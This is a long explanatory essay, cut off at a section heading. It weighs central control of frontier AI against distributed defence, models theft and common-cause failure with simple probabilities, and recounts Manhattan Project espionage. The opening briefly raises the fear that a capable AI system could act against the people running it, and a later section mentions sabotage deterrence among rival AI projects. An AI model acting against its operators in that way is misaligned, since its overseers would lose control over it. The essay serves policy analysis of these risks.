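# Central Control of AI as a Single Point of Failure: Theft, Capture, Insider Misuse and State Seizure

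## The case against central control of AI, and the case for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) models can now write software, answer technical questions in biology and chemistry, and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities would help someone break into a power company's network or grow a dangerous virus, and some researchers also fear that a capable enough system could act against the people running it. Governments, companies and academics have therefore proposed limits on who may build, hold or use the most dangerous capabilities. In a central control regime, one or a few bodies decide this. The main alternative is distributed defence, in which many defenders, such as hospitals, software firms, public health agencies and households with an air filter, protect themselves and none of them controls the others.

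Critics of central control argue that a licensing office or a guarded laboratory is a single point of failure, an engineering term for a component whose failure alone defeats the whole system, such as a town's only bridge. Their opponents answer that for some technologies every additional holder is also a possible point of failure, so three holders create fewer of them than three million.

### Three control points

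Central control of AI would start with chips, because training one of the most capable models takes many thousands of specialised processors that very few companies can design or manufacture. A government that controls sales of these processors can keep a rival state or a private group from assembling enough computing power. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips. Stricter proposals would require owners to register their chips, or require the hardware to report its location.

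The second control point is the licence. A licensing body would decide who may train or release a model above some threshold. California came close to this in 2024 with SB-1047, a bill that would have required safety tests, but not a licence, from developers of models costing over $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Thresholds of this kind become outdated quickly. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain whose essays supply much of the case against central control, gives the example of DeepSeek v3 in *d/acc* (2025). This Chinese model was close to the best of its day, and he puts its training cost at $6 million.

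Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, mostly keep their model weights private. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. When the weights stay on the company's servers, customers send requests over the internet, and staff can watch for misuse and close accounts. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, and nobody can recall them afterwards. Some plans would centralize control further by gathering all frontier work into one national or international project.

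Chip controls and training licences both act before a model exists. They lose most of their effect on a model once a copy of its weights is outside the developer's custody, because running the model takes a small fraction of the hardware needed to train it.

### Four ways a control point fails

Theft gives what the controllers are guarding to someone they never approved, as when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Regulatory capture occurs when those being regulated steer the regulator towards their own interests, for instance when the largest laboratories persuade a licensing body to demand tests that only they can afford. Insider misuse is committed by someone who already has access. The FBI concluded, for example, that a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. State seizure occurs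 when a government takes command of a control point by ownership, order or threat, as when a ministry tells a laboratory to drop its limits on military use or lose its government business.

Theft and insider misuse break the controllers' rules, but capture and seizure can put someone else in charge of the control point while leaving every rule in force. Better security therefore does not prevent capture or seizure.

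### The decentralist argument

Buterin published *My techno-optimism* (2023) days after OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. The board was partly a safeguard, with the power to overrule commercial interests. In Buterin's account, five people made key decisions based on secret information and refused to explain them until staff threatened to leave. He found the same flaw in "far too many plans to save the world", which give a small group "extreme and opaque power". One example is a proposed multinational consortium to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most intellectual work. He thinks such a consortium, if it succeeded, would have a natural path to becoming a minimal world government.

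Buterin also expects AI to make a bad central power worse than any before it. Old empires were large and had few officials, so rulers had to delegate, and opponents could always regroup in some distant province. Machines that gather and interpret information end the shortage of people to keep watch. He fears that a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, could then subdue a whole country, perhaps permanently.

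Buterin's alternative is d/acc, which he expands as decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It aims to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and that do not require anyone to hand more power to a central authority. He imagines a pandemic in 2042, after wastewater monitoring and open-source analysis have stopped two earlier outbreaks. Pocket air testers receive an update that detects the new virus, air filtering slows transmission, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from published instructions within weeks. Nobody has the power to order a lockdown, and only about 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, but the outbreak still dies away in two months.

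In the same essay, he objects to safety by central control because "the center is often itself the source of risk." He cites Covid, writing that research funded by several governments may have started the pandemic and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The claim about the pandemic's origin remains unproven, as his wording allows. The WHO's delay is a better example because one body's mistake shaped advice in many countries at once.

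Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, do not share Buterin's worry about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), which they consider incoherent as usually conceived. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, predicts that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. But they have a similar distrust of central points of control. They criticize nonproliferation, their term for export controls on hardware and software, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open-weight release. They argue that enforcement would have to grow harsher to stay effective, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. The policy would be fragile, because a society that had relied on scarcity would have few other defences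 if someone leaked the weights or an adversary learned to train a comparable model. Concentration also risks monoculture, where many organizations rely on the same product and one flaw affects them all. Their example is the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

They want resilience instead, meaning the capacity of a system to absorb harm and keep working. They explain it with phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to steal passwords. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, because the difference lies in what the sender does next. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training catch the fraud at the receiving end, whether a person or a model wrote the message. For biological weapons, they would place safeguards on the purchase of materials and equipment, which an attacker needs with or without a chatbot.

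In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan note that nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation. Even then, it could be enforced only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and AI has no bottleneck that is as hard to get around. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to close off dangerous capabilities would have to restrict open-weight models and then access to commercial ones, and they expect each step to create pressure for the next. They cite the American campaign against encryption software, which included export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer before courts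 and the executive rolled the restrictions back. In that case the government's powers did expand, but ordinary institutions later reversed the expansion.

Adam Thierer argues against government ownership of AI companies in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He is responding to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of the large AI companies, and to reports that Trump administration officials had discussed taking shares in such firms or part of their profits. Thierer calls outright ownership hard nationalization and equity stakes or profit-sharing soft nationalization, and rejects both. He argues that officials with a stake would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserved support, instead of leaving that to competition. He also warns of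 harm to free speech. His argument is mainly about lost innovation and political power, and someone could accept all of it and still want a strict rule on who may hold a model that helps design pathogens.

Opposing central control does not by itself create a defence against attack. Buterin differs on this point with effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement for faster technological progress in general. He wrote in *d/acc* that decentralized acceleration without special attention to defence may prevent one group's dictatorship, but where attack is easier than defence it leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a self-appointed protector who takes over permanently. He later debated Guillaume Verdon, a leading figure in e/acc and founder of the chip company Extropic, in a16z's podcast episode *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (April 2026). They discussed whether anyone can or should steer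 AI progress, as well as concentrated power and open source.

None of these writers numbers his premises. The argument about safety that their texts share runs in four steps:

1. A control point attracts attackers, because whoever wants the capability, or wants power over it, knows where to go.
2. When a control point fails, everyone who relied on it loses protection at once.
3. Separately run defenders fail one at a time, and the damage stays local.
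4. Many separate defences are therefore safer than one control point.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which holds only if the defenders really are separate. Buterin knows from his work on Ethereum that this is hard to arrange. The network runs on several independently written programs so that a bug in one will not bring it down, yet one of them, Prysm, once had a share of over 70%. He reports in *My techno-optimism* that its share fell below 45% through deliberate, coordinated effort, not an automatic market process. He also doubts that a world of many rival superintelligent AIs would stay balanced, because the strongest could improve itself and pull ahead of the others. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation from many bodies, which the US federal government is not known for managing well.

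### The argument for fewer holders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the opposing case its best-known form in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it, and nobody can check the urn for one beforehand.

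Bostrom's central thought experiment supposes that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In reality, nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only states have managed it. If the easy method existed, nearly everyone would leave it alone, but in a population of billions a few people would use it out of hatred, delusion or a wish to extort. Bostrom calls those willing to destroy on that scale, even if they would suffer greatly for it, the "apocalyptic residual". Cities could not survive for long in such a world, however well most of their inhabitants behaved. Ordinary variation among people would be enough to destroy them once the means were easy to get, even without a tyrant or a failed institution.

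Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization moves beyond its present condition of weak preventive policing, weak global governance and widely varied motives. He extends this reasoning to a world where everyone wears a "freedom tag" that streams video and audio to machines trained to spot anyone making a weapon. Buterin quotes the passage as an example of how far the wish for central control can go. Bostrom himself warned that building the means of total surveillance creates a risk of tyranny even if its builders never intend one, but he argues that some technologies could make going without such surveillance worse.

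Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang applied this reasoning to AI in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025). They compare advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and they are particularly concerned about terrorists, because a capable model could supply the expert guidance that someone trying to make a biological weapon lacks. They therefore propose that governments track high-end chips somewhat as they track fissile material, protect model weights from theft, and require safeguards inside the models. Defence against a biological attack is slower and more expensive than the attack itself, because one group can release a pathogen in one place, and every country then has to detect it, produce a vaccine and deliver it.

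*Superintelligence Strategy* opposes leaving superintelligence in the hands of a single holder. It argues that an American race for a monopoly would provoke rivals to sabotage the project through cyberattacks or strikes on its data centres. According to the paper, the threat of such sabotage, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, would deter any state from trying. The control it proposes would keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors, while several great powers monitored one another.

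Two further arguments support central control. Kapoor and Narayanan report Thompson's view that AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because its dangerous abilities can emerge without developers foreseeing them, which would leave defenders preparing for the wrong attack. Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay came from people working on AI safety, who argued that society could build every defence he describes if it had half a century, but that AGI may be three years away and superintelligence another three years after that. On that timeline, they argued, accelerating beneficial technologies would be too slow, and someone would have to hold back harmful ones.

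The argument for central control also comes down to four steps:

1. Some capabilities allow one careless or hostile holder to harm everyone.
2. No defence that could be ready in time would contain that harm.
3. Any large group of holders will include someone careless or hostile.
4. Fewer holders therefore mean fewer chances of disaster.

The second step deserves the most scrutiny. In computer security, defenders have often kept up. Kapoor and Narayanan note that freely available automated tools have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years, and that defenders gained from them because they had deeper access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan are more cautious in 2026 than they were in 2025. They now say that AI might again upset the balance between attack and defence, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

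The word "holder" is also ambiguous. A licence register would list a laboratory with thousands of employees as one holder, but for Bostrom's argument every employee who can copy the weights counts as one. Reducing the number of holders gives each remaining holder more power without making them any more trustworthy.

### Where the two sides meet

The disagreement is narrowed by the conditions under which each side says it would give way. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if future AI is a superintelligence, nonproliferation is an appealing and "possibly even a necessary" measure, and that open models could make such a system harder to contain. Buterin prefers legal liability for harm, but if that proved too weak, he would support having the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two, using a scheme of chip signatures shared among international bodies.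 On the other side, Bostrom has argued since 2002 for differential technological development, the principle that society should speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. Buterin credits the literature on that principle as one source of his own programme.

Both sides also value time. Kapoor and Narayanan think that evaluating models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare, and they now call chip export controls a modest intervention, though a weak barrier against misuse. Buterin thinks a year of emergency effort could be worth a hundred years of complacency. But he regards any hardware limit as a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. A control point that holds for eighteen months may be well worth having if people use that time to prepare.

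Some measures fit both the case for central control and the case against it. The defences Kapoor and Narayanan recommend include screening orders for synthetic DNA, which works only where a supplier can refuse a customer. Each supplier is therefore a small control point, and the screening fails if one supplier does not take part.

What remains in dispute is largely factual: whether a single failure among many defenders would stay local, and whether a control point could hold for long enough to be worth its dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against settling such matters with probability estimates, because forecasters of AI catastrophe have no class of similar past events to count and their figures often differ by orders of magnitude. For control points the position is somewhat better. States have guarded weapon designs and licensed printers and broadcasters, and historians know a good deal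 about how those arrangements failed. The famous failures are a biased sample, since control that works leaves little trace, so they cannot give a failure rate for AI. They can show what tends to go wrong, if one puts the same four questions to each:

- How likely was the failure, given the number of people who had the motive and the access?
- How far did the damage spread beyond the place where the failure began?
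- How soon did anyone outside the culprits notice?
- How much of the damage could anyone reverse?

The answers make up an arrangement's failure profile. Two arrangements that fail equally often can have very different profiles. For example, a government can restore a licence that it wrongly revoked, but a laboratory has no way to retrieve every copy of a stolen file.

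## How one strong barrier and many separate defences fail

The arguments for many defenders and for few holders can both be right, because the first is about hospitals and software firms that each protect themselves, and the second is about copies of one secret. A guarded laboratory usually has a third arrangement, with several barriers in front of a single copy. The risk follows a different formula in each arrangement, and a cause that strikes every part at once harms some arrangements more than others.

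### Barriers, holders and defenders

A thief who has to pass several barriers succeeds only if all of them fail. Suppose each of n barriers fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, meaning that one barrier's failure makes the others no more likely to fail. The chance that all of them fail is then pⁿ. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* includes Jonathan Bendor's example of car brakes. If each braking circuit fails one time in ten, two independent circuits both fail one time in a hundred, and three all fail one time in a thousand. By the same rule, five independent barriers that each fail one time in ten would let a thief through once in 100,000 attempts.

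When several holders have the same secret, a theft from any one of them is enough to lose it. If each holder has a probability p of losing the secret, the chance that at least one of n holders loses it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a yearly theft risk of 2% per holder, the chance is 2% with one holder, 18% with ten and 87% with a hundred. To bring the joint risk for ten holders back down to 2%, each would have to cut its own risk to about 0.2%.

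The risk of theft accumulates over years as it does across holders. A single laboratory with a 2% yearly risk has an 18% chance of a theft within ten years. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studies accidents and security in nuclear organizations, told Stanford News (2017) that insider threats that are unlikely on any given day become likely over time. He noted that each of the US military services has had a spy, a dangerous leaker or a terrorist in its ranks.

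If a hundred hospitals each have a 10% chance of being closed by a cyberattack this year, the expected number of closures is ten, whether they fail independently or all together. If they all depend on one flawed product and fail together, there is a 90% chance that none close and a 10% chance that all of them do. If they fail independently, the number of closures will usually be between 4 and 16. The chance of more than 20 closures is less than 1 in 1,000, and the chance that all hundred close is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

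Independent defenders fail at least as often as a single barrier, and at least one hospital would close in all but about one year in 40,000. Their advantage is that when ten hospitals close, the other ninety can still take their patients. This matters only where losing everything at once is worse than losing the same amount piece by piece, which is true of hospitals and probably of power grids. The damage must also stay where it started. If one careless defender can release something that spreads to all the others, the formula for holders applies instead, and adding more defenders increases the danger.

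### Failures with a shared cause

In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded. The aircraft had three separate hydraulic systems so that it could lose one or two and still steer, but shrapnel cut all three. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model. The model assumes that a fixed fraction of each component's failures, written β, comes from causes that disable all the components together. The chance that all n components fail is then roughly

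βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term is the chance of a shared failure. The second is the chance that the components fail separately but at the same time. If p is again 0.1 for each of the five barriers and one tenth of failures are shared, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.09⁵, or about 0.000006. All five barriers then fail together about once in 100 attempts, compared with once in 100,000 if every failure were independent. The figure is 1.8% with two barriers and 1.07% with three, and adding more cannot bring it below 1%.

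In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a presentation from NASA's Ames Research Center, Jones (2025) writes that common-cause failures typically make up one tenth of all failures in engineered systems. He concludes that adding identical units beyond two or three usually helps little. It is better to use units that have different technologies and manufacturers and don't share power, controls or a location.

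The barriers around a secret laboratory depend on the same managers, who choose the guards, vet the staff and pay for the network security, so one bad manager can weaken all of them. A government that takes over the laboratory opens every barrier with a single order. For that kind of failure, β is close to 1 however many barriers there are.

Shared causes of failure have the opposite effect on holders of the same secret. If ten holders always fail together or not at all, the chance of at least one theft drops from 18% back to 2%, and ten thefts in the same year do little more harm than one.

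| Arrangement | What counts as failure | If failures are independent | If all failures are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five barriers, 10% risk each | All five fail | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Ten holders, 2% risk each | At least one loses the secret | 18% | 2% |
| A hundred defenders, 10% risk each | All hundred fail | Practically zero | 1 in 10 |

Even if only a tenth of the hospitals' failures have a common cause, the yearly chance that all hundred close at once rises from practically zero to about 1%. Security software can be such a cause, as with CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024.

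### Testing whether separate work fails separately

Software engineers have tested whether people who work separately make independent mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's output. Estimates of its reliability assumed that the versions failed independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, and they tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

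Knight and Leveson had twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to read radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million simulated cases and checked its answers against a heavily tested reference version.

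Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two of the 1,255 cases, eight programs failed.

The two universities were at opposite ends of the country, yet programmers at both made some of the same mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically sound but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others knew that three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is zero, but forgot that the same is true at 180 degrees. About half of the faults affected more than one program.

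Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and three of his former students rejected the experiment as a casual classroom exercise with too few acceptance tests and too small a problem. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In UCLA's own study of six programs, 82 faults were removed before acceptance, and only two of them were identical.

Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after their first results. They wrote that counting identical faults does not test whether programs fail independently, because two quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that UCLA had tested for independence. UCLA's specification also prescribed the algorithms in such detail that the designs were nearly identical. A NASA-led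 group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had meanwhile collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities for *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Knight and Leveson report that this study also rejected independence.

Knight and Leveson have the better case on the statistical question, since their critics offered no test that showed the opposite result. The critics had a point about scale, because programs of a few hundred lines are far smaller than an airliner's software. Knight and Leveson themselves said the result might not extend to other applications.

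Voting did help. In the Knight and Leveson figures, a single program failed in about 700 cases per million on average, and a vote among three failed in about 40. If failures had been independent, the vote would have failed only about once per million, given the programs' individual failure rates. Separate authorship therefore made the system nearly 20 times more reliable, while independent failures would have made it several hundred times more reliable.

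Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults that cause correlated failures. How to make versions fail independently has become a practical question again because language models make extra versions cheap to produce. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with generating many versions from one specification. Whether those versions fail independently depends on how far the models share their errors.

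### When more guards mean less security

After the September 2001 attacks, officials and experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make them less secure.

Sagan used aircraft engines to explain the danger, in an extract that Farnam Street reproduces. An extra engine can keep the aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures are of this destructive kind. If each engine also has a 1% chance of failing, an aircraft with one engine has a 1% chance of being lost. With two engines the chance falls to 0.8%, but with three it rises to 1.2% and with four to 1.6%. Extra components eventually stop helping in the beta-factor model, but here they eventually do harm because each adds its own chance of destroying everything.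 According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

A guard can also be an attacker. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. Each new guard adds to the defence but is also one more person who knows the site and might sell that knowledge.

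Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking. Guards, unlike spare engines, know about one another and may relax as a result. His third is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they trust the backup. Sagan interprets the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 as an example. Managers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, first supported a delay because cold might stiffen a rubber seal. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that there was a second seal, but the cold stiffened both. Other accounts of that decision put more weight on pressure to launch or on NASA's habits of accepting risk, so Challenger is weaker evidence for overcompensation than Sagan suggests.

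In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, accepted that guards are not independent components but doubted that the effects were strong enough to matter. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. Bunn changed this so that each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.85, the force becomes much stronger than it ever does in Sagan's version and never collapses. With 0.95, it approaches full effectiveness. Bunn had no public data to choose between these curves, though he thought it telling that so many sites employ large guard forces.

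He also found that a larger guard force can improve security. If three attackers face five guards, one traitor among the guards could be fatal, but one among twenty should make little difference. A larger force can also station two people wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, likewise thought the pitfalls of redundancy were overstated.

Navid Ghaffarzadegan later simulated a guard force in *How a System Backfires* (2008). With infiltration in the model, security fell as managers hired more guards, because the managers' capacity to supervise did not grow. Shirking made the fall worse. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, but it left the system more exposed to infiltration. Ghaffarzadegan built the model from Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows that they can produce this effect, not that real guard forces behave this way. Bunn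 proposed settling the matter by measuring how forces of different sizes perform in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage. That would be much better evidence than either model.

### Rich targets and weak ones

These calculations hold p fixed for each site, but p depends on who attacks and on how much defence the owners can afford. Bunn notes that guards who can defeat three attackers may be helpless against ten. American regulators therefore specify the attack a site must be able to defeat, and they set a larger one for nuclear weapons facilities than for commercial power plants. Both protection and the effort attackers are willing to make rise with the value of the target.

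Suppose a government replaces ten laboratories, each with an independent 2% yearly risk of theft, with one. Spies who had divided their efforts among the ten would all target the one that remains. It would still be safer than the ten unless its yearly risk exceeded 18%, which is the chance of at least one theft across the ten and nine times the risk at each. Ten laboratories that share one security budget may also each be easier to rob than a single laboratory would be. If each had a 5% yearly risk, the chance of at least one theft would be 40%.

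An attacker who can choose will also look for the weakest holder. If nine laboratories each have a 1% risk of theft and a tenth has a 20% risk, the chance of a theft somewhere is 27%, compared with under 9% without the tenth. A rule that excludes the careless laboratory could therefore do more good than merging the nine careful ones.

A small hospital has some protection from burglars and spies because it holds little worth stealing and they have to spend time on each hospital they visit. Software removes much of that protection because an attacker can send the same attack to thousands of hospitals with little extra effort. None of them can afford the security of a national laboratory, and each may face nearly as many attempts as it would if it were the only target.

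### What the formulas cannot settle

Nobody knows p for the theft of a frontier model, or β for the barriers around it. Trials could narrow the estimates where failures are common, as they did for the 27 programs, but not where failures are meant to be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. To confirm that five barriers fail together once in 100,000 years, observers would need records from several hundred thousand years of operation at comparable sites. A laboratory that quotes such a figure has almost certainly multiplied the barriers' individual failure probabilities, which assumes the independence that is in doubt.

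A yearly probability also describes some failures poorly. Thieves try repeatedly, so a rate at least makes sense for theft. But whether a government seizes a laboratory depends on who is in power and how valuable the laboratory has become. A government that can seize one laboratory can usually seize the others in its territory at the same time, so ten laboratories in one country may offer no more protection against seizure than one.

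The formulas also leave out how soon people notice a failure and how much of the damage they can reverse. A government deciding between one laboratory and ten would need to know both, as well as p.

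## Atomic secrets stolen: the Manhattan Project and the A.Q. Khan network

During the Second World War, the United States, Britain and Canada tried to build an atomic bomb in secret. Soviet intelligence had several sources inside the project, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of an American one. Thirty years later Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, took designs for machines that enrich uranium. He used them for Pakistan's bomb programme and later sold them abroad. In both cases, the people who stole the secrets already worked inside the organisations that held them.

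### Secrecy at the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American part of the work, had its main sites in remote places. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the weapons. The Army told workers only what they needed to know for their own jobs, a practice called compartmentation. About 200,000 people took part in the three countries' efforts, but only a few hundred could have given the Soviet Union sweeping information, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study for the US Congress. Many of the others did not know their work had anything to do with a bomb.

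These measures worked against Germany and Japan. No spy from either country got into the project, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Department of Energy history. Security officers also caught several people helping the Soviet Union at laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, and dismissed them or had them drafted into the Army. At Los Alamos they listened to telephone calls and read the mail, but they caught no spies there, as the historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *Why spy?* (2015).

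The secrecy also hinted at the work it was meant to hide. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin and the news had spread widely, so physicists in many countries knew that a bomb might be possible. Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that British and American journals had stopped publishing on the subject and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to warn him. By then Moscow had held reports from agents in the British government for several months, but Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that they were disinformation and at first did not act on them.

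Vetting was the weakest part of the system. The Army handled it without the FBI and put much of its effort into excluding German, Italian and Japanese agents, since the Soviet Union was an ally. When Britain sent scientists to join the project, the Army accepted British assurances that they were loyal and made no inquiries of its own. One of them was Klaus Fuchs, whom the German secret police had listed as a communist. British officials had known about the listing since 1941 but could not check whether it was true. Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo, physicists whom OSTI also counts as Soviet spies, gained access on the same kind of assurance. All three men passed every barrier because the Army relied on one vetting process that it did not check, a common-cause failure of the kind that defeats layered defences.

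The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy blamed the haste of the war above all. Thorough checks would have taken time, and American scientists told the committee's staff almost unanimously that they could not have finished the bomb so soon without their British and Canadian colleagues. The committee also cited the need to hide the project entirely from Germany and Japan. Because even the project's existence was secret, security officers had to watch everyone and could not concentrate on the few hundred people who knew enough to do serious harm.

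### Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass

Fuchs, a refugee from Nazi Germany, offered his help to Soviet intelligence in late 1941. In 1944 he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating uranium-235, the form of uranium used in bombs. He then joined the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, where he had access to everything about the weapon. He passed on detailed figures from both places, and in June 1945 supplied a full description of the plutonium bomb. After the war he ran theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, and kept reporting to Moscow.

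American codebreakers eventually read enough of the Soviet messages from 1944 to point to him. A secret Armed Forces Security Agency memo (AFSA, 1950) dates his identification to August 1949, almost eight years after he had started spying. He confessed the following January. According to Time's *SPIES*, his name had been in a notebook among the papers of a Canadian spy case for about four years before his arrest, but nobody had made the connection.

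Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, was 19 when he contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944. He handed over a report on the laboratory that named its leading staff and their projects. Later he described implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. A Soviet official put Hall's real name in a message that month, and the codebreakers had read it by August 1950. But the government had no other evidence against him and would not reveal in court that it had broken the Soviet code. Hall admitted nothing to the FBI. The public learned about him only in the mid-1990s, when the government released the decrypted messages. He died in 1999 without being charged.

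David Greenglass, an Army machinist with no scientific training, worked at Los Alamos on moulds for the explosive lenses, shaped charges that direct the blast inwards. His wife recruited him at the urging of his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, and he gave sketches of the moulds and a diagram of the bomb to a courier, Harry Gold. When a Soviet official asked him for a formula for the lenses, he could not supply it. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy ranked him the least useful of the spies it knew about. Fuchs's confession led the FBI to Gold, and Gold led it to Greenglass, whom it arrested in June 1950.

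None of the three knew that the other two were spying. This made their reports more valuable, because Moscow feared planted information and could check Fuchs's account against Hall's. It also protected Hall, who had used a different courier, so Gold could not give him away. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that a fourth spy, the Los Alamos engineer Oscar Seborer, passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946, and his role stayed hidden for 70 years.

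The formula for several holders of one secret fits the project better than the formula for barriers. The committee counted four spies among the few hundred people who knew enough, or 1% if there were 400 such people. If each person has a 1% chance of being a spy, a group of 400 has a 98% chance of including at least one, and a group of 50 has about a 40% chance. These figures are only illustrative, because the spies shared a sympathy for communism and so their decisions were not independent. But they show why compartmentation was useful, and why a project that needed hundreds of well-informed people was unlikely to keep its secret.

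### The first Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Like the device the Americans detonated in the Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945, it used explosive lenses to compress a plutonium core, and it released about as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT. OSTI calls the two designs virtually identical. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, the Stanford historian who wrote the standard account of the Soviet project, says the Soviet bomb was a copy but probably not an exact one. Yulii Khariton, the bomb's chief designer, told Holloway that he and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, chose the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

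The most useful piece of stolen information may have been that plutonium atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger, often enough to ruin the simplest kind of bomb, in which a gun fires one piece of material into another. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to test, so they could not have measured this themselves. Learning it from Fuchs saved them from designing a weapon that would have failed.

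Even so, Khariton's team could not build what he described without checking everything, because nobody could be sure that the description was reliable, according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books. Kurchatov was not free to tell most of his colleagues where his information came from. Some assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and others admired his scientific intuition.

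The stolen material on the hydrogen bomb was worse than useless, because the American concept that Fuchs passed on in 1948 turned out to be misleading. The Soviet leadership set up two groups to study the weapon and gave the intelligence to only one of them. Andrei Sakharov, who was in the other group, came up with the design that the Soviet Union tested successfully in 1953.

### How much time the spies saved

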